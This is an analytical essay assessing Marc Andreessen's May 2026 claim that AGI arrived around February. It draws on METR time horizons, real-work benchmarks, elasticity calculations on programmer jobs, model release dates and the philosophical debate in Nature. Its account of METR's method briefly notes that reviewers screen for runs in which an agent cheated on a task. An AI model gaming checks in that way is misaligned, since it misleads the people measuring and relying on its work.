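METR, which ran the trials of open-source developers, also publishes the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

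METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
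3. An agent attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear criteria that a computer can check, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

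Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6, probably the Claude model Andreessen meant, came out less than three months later and had a horizon of about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought that was much too low. In May METR still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

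The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. Extrapolating that pace from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives the best model of December 2026 a horizon of about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. Measuring such long horizons needs harder tasks. METR added some in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

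The trend is more certain than the individual values. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which shortened some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. But a systematic error in the times recorded for people could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%.

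### Why 50% is not reliability

An employer who gave Opus 4.6 a 12-hour task could expect it to fail about half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete 80% of the time, which Metavert considers more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5 were nearly five hours at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Even at 80%, the model would fail one task in five, which most employers would not accept from a bookkeeper.

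The same curve would put the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about seven seconds, which is hardly believable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because accurate ones would need many more very short tasks. The simple curve also seems to be wrong for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

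The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, however. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks a model does well can get much more reliable work from it than the 50% figure suggests. But choosing those tasks takes skill, and at present a person usually does it.

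METR gives three reasons why even a long horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And they are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and often can't be scored by a computer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the many people who share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

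### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost the client over $600. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

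That result is older than all four models Andreessen named, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would do now. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. At about the same time, the best model on GDPval did nearly as well as the professionals, but the freelance projects were about four times as long as GDPval tasks and often required audio, video or 3D models.

The best recent evidence comes from AI companies' own research staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.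 People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which ideas to pursue.

Figures OpenAI released in November make the intern look less impressive. Its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

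A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, much shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for the older Opus 4.6 on its cleaner tasks. The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with a projection that the best models of September should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

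Naam's comparison is less damning than its ratios make it seem. The 26.7 hours is a projection from models' scores on other benchmarks. Some of the tasks employees give an agent may also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, which would make the agent's horizon look shorter. But most jobs include some vague or impossible requests, and doing a job well includes identifying them.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The person's part could be anything from a short hint to writing half the code, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. The other 12% of changes apparently needed no human help, which at a company of Google's size must be a lot of code.

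*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from their own work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test covered only one employer, whose work is demanding, but the models included the top two on Epoch's overall index of AI ability.

### Deciding what is worth doing

If AI takes over more tasks, people may be left with deciding which tasks to do, but AI may take over that work too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose research experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew conclusions from the results. Compared with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing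 power used for experiments. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is a stricter comparison than one with the average expert, and choosing experiments is close to what senior researchers do. But someone else had chosen the eight problems. In its November update, METR set a more open task by asking models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

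The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both results could easily be right, because making progress on a given question is easier to practise and score than finding one that colleagues will think is worth asking.

### Why Andreessen doesn't expect mass unemployment

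Andreessen argues that cheaper code raises the demand for code. Companies put up with bad software, or none, because programmers are expensive. If each programmer can produce far more code, many projects that weren't worth paying for become worthwhile, and companies may want more programmers.

Andreessen's firm published a longer version of the case two weeks before the episode. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He appeals to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. George expects people to use far more thinking, too, as it gets cheaper.

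Some of his examples show that an economy can absorb people who lose their jobs, but they don't suggest that demand for programmers will rise. About a third of American workers were in farming in the early twentieth century. By 2017 only about 2% were, although farm output had almost tripled. People can eat only so much, so most farm jobs disappeared and the workers moved into factories, shops and offices. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, though their average pay has risen from 87% to 99% of the average for all workers.

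Farmworkers replaced by tractors could take jobs in shops and offices because tractors couldn't do that work. An AI that matched people at all mental work could do most of the new office jobs too.

### Working the argument through

Whether cheaper code means more work for programmers depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 1.5%.

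Suppose AI multiplies a programmer's output per hour by *A*, the price of software falls to 1/*A* of what it was, and *e* stays constant. People then buy *A*ᵉ times as much software. Each unit takes 1/*A* as much human time, so total human hours are multiplied by *A*ᵉ/*A*, or *A*ᵉ⁻¹.

The table shows the hours of work left for programmers as a percentage of the original hours. The factor of 20 is Andreessen's figure for productivity, the factor of 2 is the increase in code changes per developer at the firm that ordered a doubling, and the factor of 1.3 is the measured increase in software releases.

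| Output per hour multiplied by | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 88% | 100% | 114% |
| 2 | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 20 | 22% | 100% | 447% |

So cheaper code creates work for programmers, as Andreessen claims, only if *e* is above 1. If *e* is 0.5, his 20-fold productivity gain would eliminate nearly four-fifths of their hours. He didn't give a value for *e*, and the value matters more as AI makes programmers more productive.

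An elasticity of 1.5 over such a large fall in price would also require people to buy about 89 times as much software (20^1.5). This is possible, since much of the new software could run inside companies, where customers wouldn't see it. But elasticity usually changes as the price falls, because the most valuable uses come first. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some products has limits, as a household with two cars rarely needs a third, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is near its limit. He may be right about thinking in general, but that doesn't show that demand for code written by people is far from its limit.

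The assumption about price is also optimistic, because AI agents cost money to run. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of them a day, according to Udinmwen. If output per hour rose 20-fold but the price of software fell only fivefold, then even at *e* = 1.5 people would buy only about 11 times as much software, and programmers' hours would fall to 56% of their previous level.

### When the work no longer needs a person

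A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every piece of software still takes some human time. As that time approaches zero, *A* grows without limit, and for any *e* above 1 the formula predicts more and more work for programmers. But if that time reaches zero, programmers have no work, however much software people want.

Andreessen's own forecasts of bots managing other bots move in that direction. If one developer ran 1,000 bots instead of 20, and each bot did as much as it does now, demand would have to rise another 50-fold to keep the same number of developers employed. His forecasts still have a person at the top, so the formula still applies, but a machine as smart as a person should be able to manage the bots too.

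Economists have a reply that applies even if machines are better than people at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more cheaply. Suppose an hour of AI time produces 20 small programs or 10 lesson plans, and an hour of a person's time produces one program or two lesson plans. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two programs for each lesson plan it writes, while a person gives up only half a program. As long as AI time is scarce, it makes sense for the AI to write programs and for people to write lesson plans.

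This guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. The AI can write two lesson plans in 12 minutes, while a person needs an hour. If an hour of AI time costs $200, a school might pay a person up to $40 an hour for the same work. If it costs $5, the school would pay at most $1. People would then depend on jobs where customers want a human or the law requires one, and on physical work that robots can't yet do.

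The reply is therefore strong only until computing power becomes cheap and plentiful. Researchers' large bills suggest that it is still expensive for the hardest work, but the price of any given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly. Andreessen's own firm says the price of cognition is collapsing.

Andreessen's claims about AGI and employment are consistent if "as smart as a person" means giving excellent answers, because people would still have to turn those answers into finished work. The claims are hard to reconcile if the phrase means being able to do a person's whole job cheaply, as in OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI. His view of employment is more plausible if he means the first, weaker claim about AGI.

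### What has happened to jobs so far

George's review of the evidence is useful, though he works for a firm with large stakes in AI and calls his selection of studies a sample. Most of the studies find no net effect of AI on employment, with some movement between jobs and tasks. So there was no sign of mass unemployment up to May 2026. But the coding agents that changed programmers' work had been around for only about six months, which is too short for most companies to reorganise.

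Software jobs give Andreessen some support. They have increased since early 2025, in number and as a share of all jobs, and openings for product managers have reached their highest level since 2022. George admits it is probably too soon to say whether AI is the cause. He also expects advertised developer jobs to pass their pre-pandemic level in under two years, so they were still below it in May.

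Layoffs at companies such as Meta and Intuit are weak evidence on the other side. A company that cuts jobs may be replacing people with AI, but it may also be reversing earlier over-hiring or freeing up money for data centres. Investors will probably prefer the first explanation, so a company's own account of its motives isn't very reliable. Layoffs also get more news coverage than gradual hiring.

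Entry-level work is the most worrying exception in George's essay, and he had little reason to exaggerate it. Researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau all found, to varying degrees, that entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI had become harder to find. Some of these studies also found that entry-level jobs increased where AI helps workers instead of replacing them. George adds that unemployment among young software engineers has since returned to its trend.

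A loss of entry-level jobs would be consistent with AI's test results. METR compares its tasks to work that a new employee could do with little background knowledge, and companies tend to give beginners well-defined tasks that someone else will check. Companies that hire fewer beginners because AI can do those tasks save money immediately, but they may later have too few experienced people to check the AI's work.

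## Whether "three months ago" fits the models he named

Andreessen's "three months ago" would be about 19 February, counting back from the episode of 19 May 2026. Of the four models he named, only Claude 4.6 came out near then. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 came out less than five weeks before the episode, and Gemini 3 came out six months before it.

### The release dates

Google announced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The other dates in the table come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models.

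| Company | Model he named | Release date | Days before the episode | What the company released in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 182 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 103 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 (beta) | 17 April 2026 | 32 | Grok 4.20 (17 February) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 26 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) |

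Andreessen said "about" three months, but even if that means anywhere from two to four, Claude 4.6 is the only model he named that fits. An earlier recording date wouldn't improve the fit, because GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 would have been even newer when he spoke. OpenAI gave nearly 200 partners early access to GPT-5.5, so he may have tried it before its public release, but probably not two months before.

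The charitable reading is that he meant a period and named the versions that were current when he spoke. The last column of the table supports this, because all four companies released a new model between 5 and 19 February, and those models would have fit his date almost perfectly. He had also posted on 6 April that AGI was "already here", before GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 came out, so he had probably reached his conclusion using older models.

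The uncharitable reading is that "about three months ago" was just Andreessen's impression of when AI got very good. People often say "a few months ago" without counting, and someone who had noticed a particular change in February would more likely remember which model caused it. ForkLog added to the problem by reporting that the turning point came three months earlier "following the release" of the four models, which is impossible for two of them.

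The charitable reading is probably closer to what he meant. It explains the wrong version numbers, but not why he would choose February.

### The turning points other people noticed

Programmers who wrote about a turning point that winter mostly put it earlier. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) dates it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Willison writes that coding agents had often made mistakes, but became reliable enough for daily use with these models. Many programmers found this out over the December holidays, which is probably why Karpathy dated the change to December. Within days of 19 February, Willison (2026) gave a talk on the state of language models, subtitled "It's all changed since November!"

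The best testimony for February comes from Donald Knuth, a very demanding computer scientist. In a note that Willison reprinted on 3 March, Knuth wrote "Shock! Shock!" because Claude Opus 4.6, then three weeks old, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". But his testimony concerns only one mathematical problem, which an earlier model might also have solved.

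In November 2026 Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, looked back over the year and listed these turning points:

- **November 2025:** coding agents became reliable.
- **June and July 2026:** Claude Fable 5 and similar models could reach almost any clearly defined goal if they had the right tools. He later gave two of these models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 cm.
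- **September and October 2026:** models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that were fun to play.

None of them falls in February. Willison hadn't decided whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was a fourth.

The change in games surprised him. In September he had reassured an audience that designing a fun game still required a person. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun", and it did, after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing. This is one programmer's experience, and his interests determine what he notices. But if AI became good at different kinds of work at different times, it is hard to pick one month in which it became as smart as a person.

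### How steady progress can feel sudden

Willison describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". Small gains in reliability can have this effect on long tasks. If each step of a 100-step task has an independent 98% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

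| Chance that each step succeeds | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 0% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A rise in the per-step success rate from 98% to 99.5% makes little difference on 10-step tasks, but on 100-step tasks it can decide whether AI is worth using. Suppose that briefing an agent and checking its work takes 30% as long as doing the task yourself, and that you do it yourself whenever the agent fails. At 98% per step, the agent completes 13% of 100-step tasks, and using it takes 17% longer on average than working alone. At 99.5%, it completes 61% of them, and using it takes 31% less time. A programmer who tried an agent at the lower rate would sensibly have given up on it, and one who tried again at the higher rate would think something dramatic had happened.

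The 1,000-step task still fails almost every time at 99.5% accuracy per step, so its turning point comes later. Steady improvement can therefore produce a series of apparent breakthroughs as AI becomes reliable enough for longer and longer tasks. Willison's list looks rather like this, although new skills such as 3D modelling probably require other improvements besides fewer errors per step.

People can also suddenly take notice when the models haven't changed, as many programmers did over the December holidays, or miss a change for a while. In Fowler's *November Inflection*, a programmer of almost four decades describes writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025 without realising it at the time. Andreessen was already saying in January that AI had overtaken the best programmers, so his February date may come from a slightly blurred memory of what impressed him that winter.

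### Whether AI itself jumped in February

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150 points. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The record among non-reasoning models had risen by about six points a year. Epoch drew a straight line through the scores of the reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, and the line fits well.

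A leap in February would appear as a record far above that line. The record that month, 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex, was about one point below it and only 1.2 points above December's record. The record rose by more in March, to 158.6, and in April, to 161.7, but both increases were within the range Epoch would expect. The index could miss a small jump, because the margin of error for GPT-5.3 Codex spans about six points, or five months of normal progress.

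Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more formally for a change of pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration, apparently due to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The fourth, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. The report came out in April, so it covered few models released after February. The three measures that showed acceleration also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

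Claude users had more reason than most to remember February. Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher on Epoch's index than Opus 4.5, which was ten weeks older. The normal pace would have added less than three points in that time. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional work with AI judges, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by about 190 Elo points, which implies winning about three in four comparisons. But part of Claude's gain was catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 Pro had reached the same level on Epoch's index in December.

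The index from Artificial Analysis, an average of ten tests, also shows companies overtaking each other. According to VentureBeat, Google went from ninth place to first in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 73, compared with 60 for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 then took first place in February, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. A change of leader doesn't mean that AI as a whole sped up. Artificial Analysis also revises its tests, so scores from different versions of the index can't be joined into one trend.

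Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up at some point after October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The estimate also covers a whole year at one company and doesn't measure February separately.

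Epoch's index didn't rise above its old trend until the autumn. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, more than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. That score isn't exactly comparable with earlier ones because Epoch has changed its method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The change probably matters little here, since Opus 4.6 now has 156 points instead of 155.

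The index makes it harder to believe that all four of Andreessen's models became as smart as a person at about the same time, though it has no score for people and so can't show when that happened. The beta of Grok 4.3 scored 149.2, slightly below GPT-5. If Grok 4.3 was as smart as a person, then by this measure GPT-5 very probably was too, nine months before the episode. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% on their definition of AGI.

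### The paradox of the heap

If AI improves steadily, there may be no exact day when it becomes as smart as a person. An old Greek puzzle shows why this isn't a problem for Andreessen. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step a million times would mean that a million grains piled together are not a heap, which is absurd.

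Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some believe that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Others believe that there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, each with its own cut-off, and that a pile is definitely a heap only if it counts as one on all of them. Both sides accept that a million piled grains are a heap and that one grain isn't. So a vague word can clearly apply now and clearly not have applied at some earlier time, even if nobody can say exactly when it began to.

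"As smart as a person" is vague in the same way. There may be no exact day on which AGI arrived, even if critics demand one, so "about three months ago" is a reasonable kind of answer.

But Andreessen's claim requires AGI to have clearly arrived by the time he spoke. If AI is definitely AGI only when it meets every reasonable definition, the models of May 2026 were not, because they fell far short of several. They came close to the most lenient definition, which is matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, so he could fairly have said at most that AI had become a borderline case. Borderline periods also tend to be long. At the usual pace Epoch measures, models gain about 3.5 points in three months, which is less than the margin of error on most models' scores. The best models in November were therefore probably almost as close to AGI as the best models in February.

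### Being early and being wrong

Much stronger models have come out since May, so Andreessen might seem to have been merely early. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives some idea of the pace, showing that the model has fallen from second at its release to 37th.

Andreessen said in May that AGI had existed since about February, and later models can't make that true. "Early" would be a fair description if he had instead forecast AGI by the end of the year, because that could still turn out to be right.

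New tests could show that the older models had the ability all along, if GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 played unfamiliar games well or ran long projects when given better software (a better "harness"). This isn't far-fetched, since a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-5.5 would be starting from a score below 1%.

If AI met a reasonable definition of AGI by the end of 2026, what Andreessen told Rogan about February would still be false, but he would deserve some credit for seeing where AI was heading. He would have been off by less than a year on a question where serious forecasts have differed by decades, and much closer than people who expected AGI in 2050.

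## Who else says AGI has arrived, and who says it has not

Before Andreessen's interview with Rogan, several people had already said that AGI existed, and others said so later in 2026. Their statements support his claim less than their number suggests, because they mean different things by AGI and give different dates for its arrival. Those who say it has not arrived range from researchers who expect it before 2028 to one who thinks language models are the wrong way to build it.

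### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful published case comes from four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. In February 2026 *Nature* published their comment article, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", and their answer was yes. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of it, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, describe the argument, which runs roughly like this:

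1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a person can do. It takes breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each).
2. It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.
3. No individual person is free of errors or has mastered every field, so it would be unfair to demand either of AI. An AI also doesn't have to work like a human brain or be smarter than people.
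4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge AI in the same way.
5. The evidence comes in three levels: adequate conversation, expert performance (such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving) and revolutionary scientific discovery. Frontier models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach the third.
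6. So current language models have general intelligence.

Andreessen's argument is similar, but Chen and colleagues defend a premise he left out, that giving good answers is enough for general intelligence. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent even though it never set itself a goal. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and adapting while pursuing them, which such an oracle would not do.

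The third step is the one I would expect a sceptic to attack first.

 

No person has mastered every field, but people's gaps differ from the models'. Hardly anyone can do both number theory and heart surgery, but an AI that can't remember yesterday's conversation or get better at a job over several months has a gap that almost no person has. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that people can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics mention tasks that need a body.

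### Objections and published replies

Chen and colleagues reject the objection that general intelligence requires a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent because of it. Conner replies that Hawking still had a body, and that the serious version of the objection is about learning from feedback rather than movement.

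On hallucinations, they say people also have false memories and state them confidently. But one commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers she is unsure of. Two of the strongest models of late 2026 still guess at least half the time when they don't have the correct answer.

They answer the complaint that models learn slowly by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. This works for skills that a model already has. It doesn't answer the separate complaint that models learn little from experience once their training ends, because a chess master who could never learn another opening would soon start losing.

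*Nature* printed at least two replies. One was a short version of the argument Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that high scores on known tests don't show this competence, partly because companies can train models on very similar material.

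They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to give confident verdicts. People and models can therefore agree on easy cases for different reasons. The research dates from 2025, though, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate of guessing suggests that language models need not be overconfident.

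The other reply, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), rejects the comparison in step 4. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people say and do, but not for what language models do, because engineers built the models to predict the next piece of text and that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour.

This seems hasty. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it solved a particular problem, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a person did. By that standard, people would also stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works, though presumably they would still be intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people still count because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the mechanism isn't what matters.

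The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger version of the point on Daily Nous. A glance at a piece of fruit in a shop is normally a reliable way to tell that it grew on a plant, but not once you learn that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, companies train language models on human writing, so human-sounding answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This is a good reason to discount fluent conversation, but a much weaker reason to discount a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, because there was no human solution to copy.

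Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further and says that computers can only simulate intelligence, as stage magicians only simulate magic. He defines real intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and he thinks computers process symbols without grasping what they mean. No test result could change his mind, so his objection, like Block's, has little bearing on a claim about how good AI's answers are.

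The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether AGI has arrived. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### The declarations from industry

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, whose company makes most of the chips used to train AI, has said at least three times that AGI has arrived. In November 2025 he said "We are already there" and called the matter "a bit of an academic question", according to Analytics Drift.

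Jensen Huang made the second declaration in March 2026 on Lex Fridman's podcast. Kahn (2026) explains in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Fridman had proposed an unusual test, which was whether AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, but added that Fridman "didn't say forever", so the company could collapse afterwards. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, so he evidently didn't mean that AI could do whatever he can.

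On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang's post added nothing to the evidence OpenAI had already published, though Nvidia's ties to OpenAI don't make him wrong.

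Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, made a more cautious claim on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm. He suggests in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people get used to AI abilities that would have amazed them a few years earlier. Andreessen explains the lack of headlines in a similar way, and Achiam's explanation is no better evidence that AGI has arrived.

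Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported. Astra's ability to operate a computer was an important part of his reasoning, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview from about April 2026, which Versolexis transcribed, he had expected AGI "within the next couple years". He thought its abilities would still be uneven, but that it would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

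Brockman's reason at least fits his earlier description of AGI. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI omitted one of its own benchmarks of economic work from the launch, which is awkward because its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

These people give different dates from Andreessen and from each other. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini said that AI had been at human level for more than two years, or since early 2024 at the latest. Brockman thought AGI was still to come at about the time Andreessen posted that it was "already here". Andreessen was wrong in May if Brockman was right in both April and September.

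### What the Microsoft clause did

For years, an AGI declaration by OpenAI could have had large financial consequences. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it commercial rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's non-profit board would reportedly decide when AGI had been reached. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract, and a 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

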